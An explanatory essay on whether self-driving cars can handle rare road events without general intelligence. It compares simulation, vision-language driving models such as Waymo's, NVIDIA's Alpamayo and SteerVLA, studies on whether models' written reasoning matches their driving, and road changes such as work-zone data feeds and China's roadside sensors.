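Simulation lets a company test its software on events that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, with traffic that reacts to the car. This matters when testing events such as a vehicle cutting across three lanes, because in a replayed recording the other cars would carry on as before even if the Waymo swerved towards them.

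In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were sceptical of using simulation to show that a car is safe. A simulator that accurately predicts crashes for one version of the software may fail for the next if the new version confuses human drivers by doing something odd and the simulated drivers don't react as real ones would. They concluded that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the car safe.

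Staged release is a partial answer, since real drivers and pedestrians react to the car while the service is still small. In March 2026 Waymo was running driverless cars in Nashville without public riders. In September it began letting people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa ride a few at a time, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Six weeks later anyone in San Diego or Tampa could use the service, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). But a small service covers too few miles to be a good test for very rare events.

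### Why smarter models are not a shortcut

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi hope to do without much of this machinery. According to Axios, they say their end-to-end systems can perform humanlike reasoning. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that better AI is not a shortcut to driverless cars. He said that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate, and that a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake as a chatbot user can. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its operating scale.

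Mobileye had made a similar case three years earlier, after Tesla indicated that it would switch to a single network. *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023) argued that an end-to-end model might soon drive for a few hours between failures, but that each further tenfold improvement would be harder than the last. Both companies sell the alternative to end-to-end models, and neither argument shows that such models can't eventually become reliable enough. Axios itself thinks that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path.

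Dolgov makes a related argument that driver assistance and full autonomy are "fundamentally two different problems", although many people expect Level 2 assistance systems to improve until they no longer need a driver. A company can quickly build a decent assistant by training a vision-language model to output a path. It will drive well in normal conditions, and a supervising driver can handle the others. Without that driver, the company needs the simulator, the safety checks and a great deal of evidence about rare events. He cites an engineers' rule of thumb that every additional nine of reliability, as in going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes ten times more work.

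Waymo's *10 AI Lessons* adds that a human supervisor can hide problems, perhaps by smoothing over an awkward moment without noticing. This is a good reason to distrust supervised miles as proof that a car can drive alone, but a weaker reason to think that driver assistance and driverless cars need different technology. Agarwal says that GM plans to use one system for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. But GM's plan starts with the more capable system and cuts it down, so it doesn't contradict Dolgov's claim that assistance won't simply grow into autonomy. Dolgov also grants that work on assistance helps and that a company could get from assistance to autonomy.

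### Surprises inside the domain

People do unexpected things even in a restricted domain, and Waymo admits that it can't find every edge case in advance. It argues that the car doesn't have to recognize a situation as long as its checks detect the danger. This probably works well when a man runs into the road with a firework, if the car stops for any person or unknown object in its path.

Relying on the car to stop safely when it detects trouble works less well for the traffic break on Interstate 280. The sensors could all have correctly detected an opening near the patrol cars, and a slow path into it might also have passed a collision check. The car had no reason to make a safe stop unless its software recognized that the police had closed the road. This is the most serious problem for the view that engineering and restricted operating areas are enough, because sometimes a car can detect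 trouble only by understanding the scene.

Extra checks don't help if they all miss the same thing. The calculation of three failures in a million assumed that the three systems fail independently, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that different sensors may find the same situations difficult. One remedy is to make the backup as different as possible. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs a group of learned perception models that vote with a fallback that uses no AI. This should protect against strange errors in the networks, but the simpler fallback is unlikely to understand a traffic break any better than they do.

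Engineers could instead make the trigger cruder, so that a car always waits behind patrol cars blocking several lanes, regardless of why the officers are there. But a cruder trigger will also cause more unnecessary stops.

### When stopping is dangerous

Needless stops can cause crashes. *Vision Zero*, by Mobileye engineers, calls sudden emergency braking "scary and dangerous" because a driver behind may hit the car. It proposes braking earlier and more gently, before the gap becomes critical. This should work well when a car is following another one, but it can't help much when the software detects late that the car has entered a closed construction zone, where there may be no good place to stop.

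The safe stop is a much better substitute for understanding on a city street than on a freeway, because cars on a freeway move faster. Dolgov said that freeways are usually uneventful but that bad events there have much more severe consequences, because "everything is quadratic in speed". A car's energy and braking distance are both nearly seven times greater at 65 mph than at 25 mph. Even in a city, the safe stop can fail when many cars use it at once, as happened on a small scale with Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut.

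### New roads, weather and countries

Whenever a company widens its cars' operating domain, the cars meet new kinds of rare situations. The clearest example is Waymo's freeway driving in 2026. The company paused it in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed it in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Whatever Waymo changed over the summer didn't solve the problem, because construction zones were an issue again by November, this time on Highway 101, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026).

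Snow brings different problems. Dolgov said that it affects the whole system, including sensor heating and cleaning and control on slippery surfaces, and that a better model alone doesn't provide these. This is hard engineering, but little of it requires common sense. London and Tokyo also need new data and testing, although driving on the left is, in his words, "not that hard for computers". He saw no gap in the core technology in March, eight months before Waymo's cars had to leave the freeways.

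The best reply is that a company can reverse an expansion that goes badly. Waymo withdrew from freeways but kept driving on city streets, where its crash rate doesn't depend on whether its cars can handle a traffic break on Interstate 280. This is enough to defend the claim that a car without general intelligence can be safer than human drivers in a restricted area, but it does little to support the same claim about driving anywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a business would need cars that drive "everywhere" rather than in a few chosen cities, so even they saw restriction as a step toward that goal.

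The companies also do not rely on these methods alone for the hardest cases. Agarwal presents GM's compound system as a way to handle 99 per cent of everyday driving and leaves the long tail of rare cases to other research. Waymo's ten lessons include using a vision-language model to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision.

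## The case for adding vision-language models to driving software

A vision-language model (VLM) has probably learned from photographs and accounts of burning cars, parades and police roadblocks, even if a company's own cars have never recorded one. Many situations that are rare on the road are fairly common in what people write and photograph, so driving software could use the VLM's knowledge instead of learning about each situation from its own driving data. On this view, rare situations require broad knowledge, but a model can supply it without being generally intelligent.

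At the CES trade show in January 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA said that rare, "long-tail" cases require models that can reason about cause and effect, especially when a situation falls outside their training experience (GamesBeat, *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*).

University researchers are more guarded. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) say VLMs have powerful common sense but lack the experience needed to control a vehicle safely. When they gave Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite an image of a construction site blocking a lane, it described the scene roughly correctly but did poorly at working out what the car should do next. Much of the engineering therefore involves finding ways to use a VLM's knowledge to control the car.

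### Three ways to connect the model to the car

A company can run a vision-language model (VLM) in the car alongside a faster planner, use it in advance to train a smaller model, or extend it to output the car's path directly.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dual-system" for a VLM that runs beside a planner. The VLM takes camera images, and perhaps the route, and produces guidance, such as a sentence advising the car to slow down and keep left. The planner turns this guidance into a path and can enforce physical and safety limits. Researchers adopted this design largely because a single model that must reason and act in real time has problems with delay and safety.

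A VLM can also work entirely offline. In a process called distillation, engineers run a large "teacher" model on many scenes and train a smaller "student" model to reproduce its outputs. Only the student runs in the car, and it can be fast because it is small. But it learns the teacher's answers only for the scenes chosen for training, and it may not respond correctly to others.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the path itself. The software cuts each camera image into patches, then converts the patches, the route and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The model can then generate an explanation, one token at a time, before an output stage produces the path. Hu and colleagues list four kinds of output stage: one writes the action as text, one calculates numbers directly, one chooses among candidate paths, and one gradually refines random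 noise into a path.

### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo combines several of these methods in its Waymo Foundation Model, which it described in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A "sensor fusion encoder" handles quick reactions by combining camera, lidar and radar data over time to identify objects and their properties. A slower "driving VLM" uses camera data to interpret rare and complicated scenes. Waymo trained this model using Gemini, then fine-tuned it on Waymo's driving data. Both components feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

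Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space could drive past. The VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The traffic break on Interstate 280 posed the same kind of problem, because the road was clear but the car should have stayed out of it.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils large teacher models into smaller ones with a similar structure. The paths these smaller models produce still have to pass Waymo's onboard checks. Waymo also adapts the foundation model to run its simulator and to search driving logs for mistakes, so some of the borrowed knowledge may improve the cars without being used while they drive. None of this involves the Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to, which has no control over the car's movement or routing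 (Gangwar, 2026, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*).

Waymo's is the only system discussed here that carries the public with nobody at the wheel. Its experience is therefore valuable, but Waymo gives no figures for how often the VLM changes what a car does or how the cars would drive without it. The Interstate 280 incident came 11 months after the description. It isn't clear whether the VLM misread the scene, responded too late or had too little influence on the car's path.

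### Teaching a model why drivers act

NVIDIA has published much more detail about its own VLA in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). NVIDIA prepared 700,000 short video clips for Alpamayo-R1, with explanations of why the driver acted.

Earlier collections of explanations had several faults. Some gave vague advice, such as to be cautious. Others cited irrelevant facts like sunny weather, or explained a decision by something that happened only afterwards. NVIDIA's labelling process aims to prevent this:

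1. Find a moment at which the driver is about to change what they are doing, usually about half a second before the change.
2. Using only the two seconds of video before that moment, identify what could have caused the decision.
3. Using the six seconds that follow, choose what the driver did from a fixed list of 15 decisions, such as yielding, changing lane or moving over within the lane. A clip can have one decision about speed and one about steering.
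4. Write a short explanation that links the decision to those causes and leaves out everything else.

The list of decisions is short, but the causes are open-ended. A traffic break would fit easily, with yielding or stopping as the decision and a row of patrol cars blocking the lanes as the cause. Recognizing the cause is the hard part of such a case, since the action is ordinary.

People labelled roughly a tenth of the data. Large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest, so some of Alpamayo-R1's knowledge also comes from those models.

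### From an explanation to a path

After generating an explanation, Alpamayo-R1 has to produce a path that a car can drive. It predicts the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves for 64 steps, each a tenth of a second long. A simple model of vehicle motion then turns these values into positions.

The path decoder uses a method called flow matching. In training, engineers take the sequence of accelerations and curvatures from a real drive, $a$, and mix it with random noise, $\epsilon$:

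$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the real drive. The decoder learns to predict the direction from the noise to the drive, which is $a-\epsilon$. In the car there is no real drive to copy, so the decoder starts from noise and improves it in small steps:

$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\,v(a_t, o, r)$$

Here $v$ is the direction the decoder predicts, $o$ stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, and $r$ is the explanation. Ten steps produce a complete path. A different random start can lead to a different path, which is useful when a car could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side.

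Flow matching is much quicker than writing the path out as tokens. In NVIDIA's timing test, a five-step version took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for the tokens. Flow matching also gave smoother driving in a separate comparison, where about 97 per cent of its paths had comfortable acceleration, compared with 44 per cent for a model that output tokens.

### The measured gains on hard cases

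NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same clips that output only a path, without an explanation. On recorded drives, each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured the average distance between the closest one and the human driver's path. They also tested the models in simulation, using 75 difficult 20-second scenes rebuilt from recordings.

| Measure | Setting | Path only | With explanations |
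|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary clips | Recorded | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, hard clips | Recorded | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Scenes in which the car left the road | Simulated | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | Simulated | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | Simulated | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

The improvement is larger on hard clips than on ordinary ones, as supporters would expect. The drop in cars leaving the road is also fairly convincing, though it amounts to only about five scenes. The drop in close encounters amounts to about one scene, well within the margin of error. When the researchers counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the two models did almost equally well.

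The best-of-six measure is generous because a real car has to pick one path. In another test, the single path the model rated most likely was about two metres from the human driver's on average. In the simulator, the other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded movements whatever the car did.

NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets. The company reports that the car handled complex scenes without human intervention, but doesn't give the mileage or the number of rare events. The test shows that the system can run on a real road, but provides little evidence of how safe it is there.

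Gao and colleagues tested a two-part system, SteerVLA, in the CARLA driving simulator. One VLM receives a front camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and the route. It briefly describes the scene, then gives a detailed instruction, such as to accelerate and make a wide left turn while watching the junction. A second model uses the instruction and the image, but not the scene description, to produce the path. The researchers used Gemini to make the training instructions more precise, so that "continuing straight" might become an instruction to accelerate normally and then drift slightly right.

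The researchers compared SteerVLA with SimLingo, one of the strongest earlier systems, on 220 routes. The driving score measures how much of a route the car completes, with deductions for violations and crashes. SteerVLA scored 90.71 and SimLingo 85.94. The gap was wider on 80 routes covering 11 types of scene they considered rare, where SteerVLA scored 91.91 and SimLingo 83.87.

Nearly all of that gap comes from three types. The score rose from 62.66 to 96.50 in construction zones, from 76.86 to 100 at blocked intersections, and from 68.91 to 86.33 at traffic accidents. It did not change for a car door opening into the road, a cyclist at the roadside or a loss of tyre grip, and it fell from 100 to 95 for jaywalking pedestrians. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps a car find a way through a changed scene but adds little when it has to react quickly. However, there were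 only five or ten routes of each type, and results from 11 known types can't show what happens in a situation nobody thought to simulate.

SteerVLA was less impressive on real data. On recorded drives, where it only had to match the human driver's path, a version with larger models had an average error of 0.40 metres, against 0.37 for the best earlier system in the comparison.

Neither experiment compares a car that has a VLM with an otherwise identical car that lacks one, which would test the case for borrowed knowledge most directly. SimLingo is built on the same VLM as SteerVLA, and NVIDIA's path-only version started from the same base model as the version with explanations. The results therefore suggest only that explanations and detailed instructions make a VLM-based driver better.

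### When the words and the path disagree

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains a thousand unusual scenes recorded on real roads over two years, including closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. They posted the study in March 2026 and later revised it to cover newer models.

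The researchers scored each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A safe path that ignored the driving instruction earned at most 4. Three models that do not reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Four that do scored between 3.13 and 5.06, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 scored highest. The researchers conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes, although one of the four, AutoVLA, scored lower than two of the models that do not reason in words. The systems also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

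The study's main finding is that the paths models output often don't match their written reasoning. In one example, a model generates text stating that part of the lane is closed ahead and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, then outputs a path that goes straight on at the same speed. The researchers used software to pick out the steering and speed actions in the text and compared them with those in the path. Across ten models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, all the stated actions matched the path in only 3 to 50 per cent of scenes.

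The researchers then carried out the stated actions with a simple model of how a car moves. This improved the average score for every model except Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, so in eight of the ten models the reasoning was better than the driving. For AutoVLA, the stated actions scored higher in 86 per cent of the disagreements, ignoring ties. The table gives the results for the four driving models.

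| Model | Scenes in which every stated action matched | Score | Score without reasoning | Score when carrying out the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Removing the reasoning hardly changed the scores. When the researchers made the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models nonsensical, the paths became only moderately worse. The model that drove best of the ten was thus among those that followed their own explanations least, and following many of those explanations would apparently have made its driving worse.

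The design of these models helps explain this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo's path decoder has access at every layer to the explanation and to stored information about the images and the car's motion. It can find a good path from the images without using the explanation much.

NVIDIA had already met this problem with Alpamayo-R1. When further training rewarded the model only for good explanations, the explanations improved, but the share that matched the path fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Rewarding a match as well raised the share to 85 per cent and made the paths more accurate. Alpamayo 1.5 also had extra training to align its reasoning with its actions, as *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes, but on the harder scenes of KITScenes only 61 per cent of its individual stated actions matched its path. The two measures are not identical, but the difference suggests that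 explanations match paths less often in unfamiliar situations, where the match matters most.

The study's results call for some caution because it used recorded scenes, where other road users couldn't react to the car, and its scores correlate only moderately (0.59) with those from full simulation. The software could have misread some explanations, though it did well in tests with reworded ones. A short list of actions also loses detail. Even a human expert's actions, reduced to the same categories and carried out the same way, scored only 5.93.

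These results weaken the claim that a car handles rare events by reasoning through them in words before it acts. VLMs could still be useful for driving. Their broad knowledge might help them interpret images, and learning to explain decisions might improve a model even if its explanations don't later affect its driving.

### Delay

A language model generates its explanation one token at a time, and this takes most of the running time. On a powerful NVIDIA graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds to produce a path, just inside the 100 milliseconds that the company treats as the usual limit. Generating a 40-token explanation took 70 of those 99 milliseconds. In a released version with about 11 billion parameters, generating tokens takes 78.5 per cent of the running time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

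A car at 65 mph travels about three metres in 99 milliseconds, which is tolerable. SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds, in which a car travels 73 metres at that speed or 28 metres at 25 mph. Its faster model waited for the slower one at every step, so splitting the work between them gave no speed advantage in the tests. The delay didn't affect the driving in the simulator, because each step covered a twentieth of a second of driving however long the computation took. Gao and colleagues say they didn't try to speed up the system because they tested its driving only in simulation, and that they plan to do so with standard techniques.

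Newer models make the problem harder. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA (2026) launched in June, has 32 billion parameters for reasoning alone. One answer is to keep such models out of the car. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that NVIDIA distils Alpamayo models into the software it supplies for production vehicles. According to Electrek, the first of these vehicles, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, launched with a "Level 2+" system, so a driver still has to watch the road.

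Waymo leaves quick reactions to its sensor encoder. This should work well for a burning vehicle a few hundred metres ahead, since advice from the vision-language model is still useful if it arrives a second late. It would help less with a case like the man who ran into a San Francisco street with a firework.

### Invented causes and the problem of proof

VLMs sometimes describe things that aren't there. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate explanations may invent causes, and it can also miss real ones. In one construction zone, an early version of Alpamayo-R1 overlooked the barriers and described ordinary traffic.

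To address this, NVIDIA had another large model grade each explanation from 0 to 5 during further training. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, and the driving model then recognized the construction zone and moved right to avoid the barriers. But the grader compares each explanation with a reference, and models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the references. If the grader and those models make the same mistake, a wrong explanation can still earn a high grade.

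Other sensors offer some protection when a vision-language model hallucinates an object, since lidar can show that the object isn't there. But they can't check the model's interpretation of a scene, such as whether an officer's raised arm was an order to stop.

The danger of such a mistake depends on what the VLM can change. If it can only make the car more careful, a false report of a fire causes a detour, and a missed fire leaves the car no worse off than it would be without the VLM. But some rare situations require a car to do something it normally shouldn't do, such as crossing a red light because an officer is waving it through. A VLM that can permit this can also permit it by mistake. Waymo's onboard checks, like Mobileye's formal rules, can catch a path that is about to cause a collision, but they are much less able to catch one that looks safe and is based on a misunderstanding.

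NVIDIA argues that readable reasoning makes a model easier to check, because software or engineers can monitor the reasoning while the car drives. This would be an advantage over a network that outputs only a path, but only if the car does what the text says, and the KITScenes results show that it often doesn't.

Wagner and colleagues suggest getting round the problem by having the language model choose the actions and conventional control software carry them out. The car would then follow its stated plan by design, and engineers could concentrate on measuring how good the plans are. However, the same change made the two best drivers in their study worse.

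The plans are also hard to evaluate. Even if a model passed all 75 of NVIDIA's simulated scenes, its failure rate in similar scenes could still be as high as about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of the 75 scenes. The scenes were deliberately difficult, so that rate doesn't predict ordinary driving, but it is very far from what a driverless car would need.

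### How much this concedes

At CES, NVIDIA conceded a good deal to sceptics who say that driving needs general understanding. If long-tail cases require a model that can reason about cause and effect beyond its training, the sceptics were right about the problem, and the remaining question is whether NVIDIA has solved it. Waymo concedes less, because it uses a VLM to supplement a system that already handles most driving. But with its burning-vehicle example, Waymo accepts that detecting free space is not always enough and that driving software sometimes has to interpret the scene.

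Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) argue in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that networks trained on millions of hours of fleet driving already respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by pedestrians, and that further training on rare cases can make them safer. If they are right, a car may be able to learn what it needs from driving data alone. But much of their evidence comes from Tesla's supervised system, in which a human driver handles the cases the software gets wrong.

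Using a VLM doesn't mean that driving needs general intelligence. The results on hard clips came from a version of Alpamayo-R1 with half a billion parameters, and SteerVLA's simulated results came from two models of about a billion each. Nobody would expect models this small to learn a new trade, as a general intelligence could. On KITScenes, the more general models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 3.57 and 4.18, well below Alpamayo 2, although the study didn't include the largest general-purpose models.

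A sceptic such as Marcus could reply that a vision-language model's knowledge still comes from training data. That data covers far more of the world than any company's driving logs, so fewer situations should be completely new to the car, but some still will be. If criminals invented a trick aimed at driverless cars, for example, it would be missing from the text and images too until somebody described it.

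The KITScenes results point to a different gap, between having knowledge and using it. Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge. A model that states that the lane ahead is closed and then holds its speed has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. Training on more text and images may do little to fix that, because the model lacks a link between what it can describe and where the car goes.

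## The case for changing roads and worksites

People built roads for human drivers, who can work out what a worker's raised hand, a flashing arrow or a row of cones means. If road crews and police also sent that information to self-driving cars as data, some hard situations would become easier to handle, even if the cars were no more intelligent.

In a 2016 Wired essay, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and a colleague argued for changing roads and worksites. Highways Magazine reported that they thought making cars drive like people was "not feasible" and gave examples of what the cars did badly, such as understanding a construction worker's hand gestures. Ng considered the necessary changes modest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Baidu wants a shift in how we think about self-driving cars* mentions apps or wireless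 beacons for people directing traffic, plans filed in advance, and emergency vehicles equipped with more than sirens and flashing lights.

### Asking people to adapt

By 2018 Ng was also asking the public to change its behavior. A reporter from The Verge asked him whether a self-driving car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick without having encountered one before. Ng thought many could handle one at a crosswalk, and that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He said companies should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", instead of building AI for the pogo stick problem.

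Ng ran a fund that had invested in the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, so he had a financial interest in the answer. His argument, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018), was that software identifies pedestrians more easily at crosswalks, where road markings and lights provide context, and that people have adapted to new vehicles before. They learned to keep off railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses.

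The timing was poor because a few months earlier an Uber test car had killed a woman in Arizona as she walked her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Streetsblog USA (2018) accused technology companies of trying to shift the blame to people on foot. Marcus said Ng was redefining the goal to make the job easier. He added that if cars are safe only when separated from pedestrians and human drivers, we already have that technology in trains. Waymo and Uber said they wanted cars that could handle the world as it is.

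Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, objected that if everyone's behaviour is open to change, we should change it now and prevent the 35,000 deaths a year on American roads without waiting for driverless cars. He suggested that the government could start by asking people not to drive drunk. This is a good reply to the pogo-stick remark, since drunk driving is already illegal and people still do it. It is much weaker against Ng's 2016 proposals, which mostly concern road crews and police departments. These workers already follow written procedures, and their employers can add a step to them.

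### Streets have changed for cars before

Supporters of redesign can point to the arrival of the car as a precedent. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, compares new infrastructure for self-driving cars with the asphalt, streetlights and speed limits that governments introduced for Henry Ford's cars. The public had to adapt as well. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes how motoring groups in the 1920s tried to persuade city people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". Carmakers lobbied for laws against jaywalking, largely to prevent speed limits and other rules that might hurt sales. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor traffic, according to the University of Virginia's (2006) summary of Norton's research.

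So both streets and habits can change a great deal within a decade or two. But when streets changed to suit cars, cars were already useful and a growing number of voters owned one. Robotaxi companies would be asking for changes on behalf of a few thousand vehicles. Pedestrians also lost the use of most of the street to cars, and they may lose out again.

### Feeds of planned roadworks

The measure that has progressed furthest in the United States is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a common format for describing roadworks. A contractor reports a planned closure to a state traffic centre or types it into the state's system, giving the location, affected lanes, and start and end times. Once staff approve the entry, software publishes it in a feed that navigation companies, and in principle self-driving cars, can download.

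The Federal Highway Administration's *Connected Corridors* (2026) reports that 35 states publish work-zone data in this format or its 2025 successor, Connected Work Zones. The national registry listed 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). California is behind some other states. Its road department, Caltrans, said in a survey of agencies and suppliers that it had adopted the format for pilot projects and was still at the research stage (ITE, *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results*, 2025).

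Setting up a feed costs little compared with building roads. In 2021 U.S. DOT, the federal transport department, awarded about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states, or roughly $180,000 each. Maintaining a feed is harder, because states have to train contractors, check entries and fix errors. Caltrans receives about 50,000 closure requests a month after an initial screening. If one in a hundred had the wrong lane or time, there would be 500 errors a month.

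There is little evidence yet on whether the feeds improve safety. The Volpe Center cites an estimated 113,000 work-zone crashes and 850 deaths in 2024 as the reason for the programme, but gives no figure for how many crashes the feeds prevent.

### Equipment that reports its own position

A feed based on plans is wrong whenever the crew departs from the plan, so some states add data from the site. Colorado uses connected arrow boards, which are trailers with a large flashing arrow that signals drivers to change lanes. Each board transmits its position and whether it is on. If the work overruns, an active board keeps the closure in the feed after its planned end. Florida has standard plans for location markers at the start and end of a work zone, though designers need permission to use them.

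Contractors have to set up and maintain this equipment, and only a limited number of Colorado work zones have it. Even in those zones, the state's software has to infer from time and place which closure a board belongs to, and the state can't detect in real time whether workers are present. The same approach could extend to cones, but a long closure needs a great many of them, and the survey's list of devices doesn't include cones.

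Brad Templeton, who has worked with the delivery-robot company Starship, suggests a cheaper version in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. Crews would report the start of a job in a phone app, and old smartphones fixed inside construction machines would alert a control centre whenever a machine stopped on a road for long. The alerts could also reveal emergency repairs, which a feed of planned work would not list.

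### An overnight closure

Suppose a crew plans to close the right-hand lane of a four-lane freeway for two miles, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Counting from the left, that is lane 4.

Without a feed, a driverless car's map shows four open lanes, and the car detects the closure only when its software recognizes the warning signs, arrow board or cones. If it recognizes the cones from 200 metres away at 65 mph, it has about seven seconds to find a gap and change lanes. If it misidentifies them, it may drive in among the workers. With a correct feed, the car has the closure on its map before the trip begins, so it can take another road, or move left a mile early and slow down. Its software can also use the feed to interpret a few ambiguous orange shapes as the start of a work zone.

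Suppose the crew sets the cones one lane too far to the left, closing lane 3 as well. The feed still lists lane 3 as open, so the car has moved into it from lane 4. The car's response depends on how heavily its software relies on the feed.

| What the crew does | What the feed shows | If the feed can overrule the sensors | If the feed can only add caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes lane 4, as planned | Lane 4 closed | The car passes safely | The car passes safely |
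| Closes lanes 3 and 4 | Lane 4 closed | The car may dismiss the cones and enter lane 3 | The car has to recognize the cones and merge again |
| Leaves at 3 a.m. without reporting it | Lane 4 closed until 5 a.m. | The car avoids an open lane | The car avoids an open lane |
| Is still working at 6 a.m. | All lanes open | The car may enter lane 4 | The car has to recognize the cones, as it would without a feed |

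The design in the last column is safer because a message can close a lane, but only the car's own sensors can open one. The car still needs to recognize a work zone by itself, because the feed will sometimes be wrong. A connected arrow board would alert the car to the overrun at 6 a.m. but might not reveal the misplaced cones, since an ordinary satellite position can be off by several metres and a freeway lane is only about 3.7 metres wide.

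Caltrans says its feed updates within a minute or two of a new entry. That is fast enough for most purposes, but someone on site first has to notice a mistake and report it. Florida's operators also check closures with roadside cameras, which cover freeways well but other main roads much less.

Even an imperfect feed would probably have helped Waymo. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's July 2026 recall followed incidents that included six in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. The remedy included better identification of such closures.

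### Lane paint and separate lanes

Ng also wanted clearer lane markings and more reliable ways to learn the state of traffic lights. Templeton disagreed about the paint. Google's cars found their position using maps of the road's texture, including its cracks and jagged lane markers, so worn paint helped them, and a smooth, freshly painted road was slightly harder. Better paint might do more for a car without such a map, but local governments would have to repaint every road regularly. For lights, a car could query a city's central computer in the rare cases when its cameras couldn't make out the colour.

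Templeton's "first law of robocars" is that developers should improve the car and leave the infrastructure alone. Towns change roads very slowly, while software improves quickly, and a car that depends on altered roads can drive only on those roads. He still supported logging roadworks, which is consistent with his law because a car can use a feed of roadworks where one exists and still drive where none does.

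Dedicated lanes would create the dependence he warns about. Brooks points out that driverless trains work because walls, platform doors, bridges and tunnels keep people off the track. Vancouver's trains still have attendants and staff watching cameras. To separate driverless cars in the same way, a city would have to build new lanes or take existing ones from other drivers. Freeways already provide some of this separation, with no crossings and almost no pedestrians, but Waymo's cars got into trouble there because work crews and police had to enter the road. Crews and police would have to enter dedicated lanes too.

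### China's roadside sensors

China has tried a much more ambitious plan, called "vehicle-road-cloud". Equipment at junctions monitors traffic and sends what it detects to a cloud platform, which combines the data and radios information to cars. A camera on a pole can detect a pedestrian hidden from the car by a parked bus. 环球网's *车路协同技术创新白皮书发布* (2021) reports that Tsinghua University and Baidu proposed grading roads from C0 to C5 by how much of this help they provide. The car has less to do on a higher-grade road, so a car that normally needs a supervising driver could drive itself on a C4 road.

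The equipment is expensive. China Daily's *Vehicles, road and cloud key to future of driving* (2024) puts the cost of Beijing's project at 9.94 billion yuan for 6,050 junctions, or about 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) per junction. That is more than the average American grant for a whole state project. Industry insiders cited in Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* estimate that the national plan will cost 2.7 trillion yuan.

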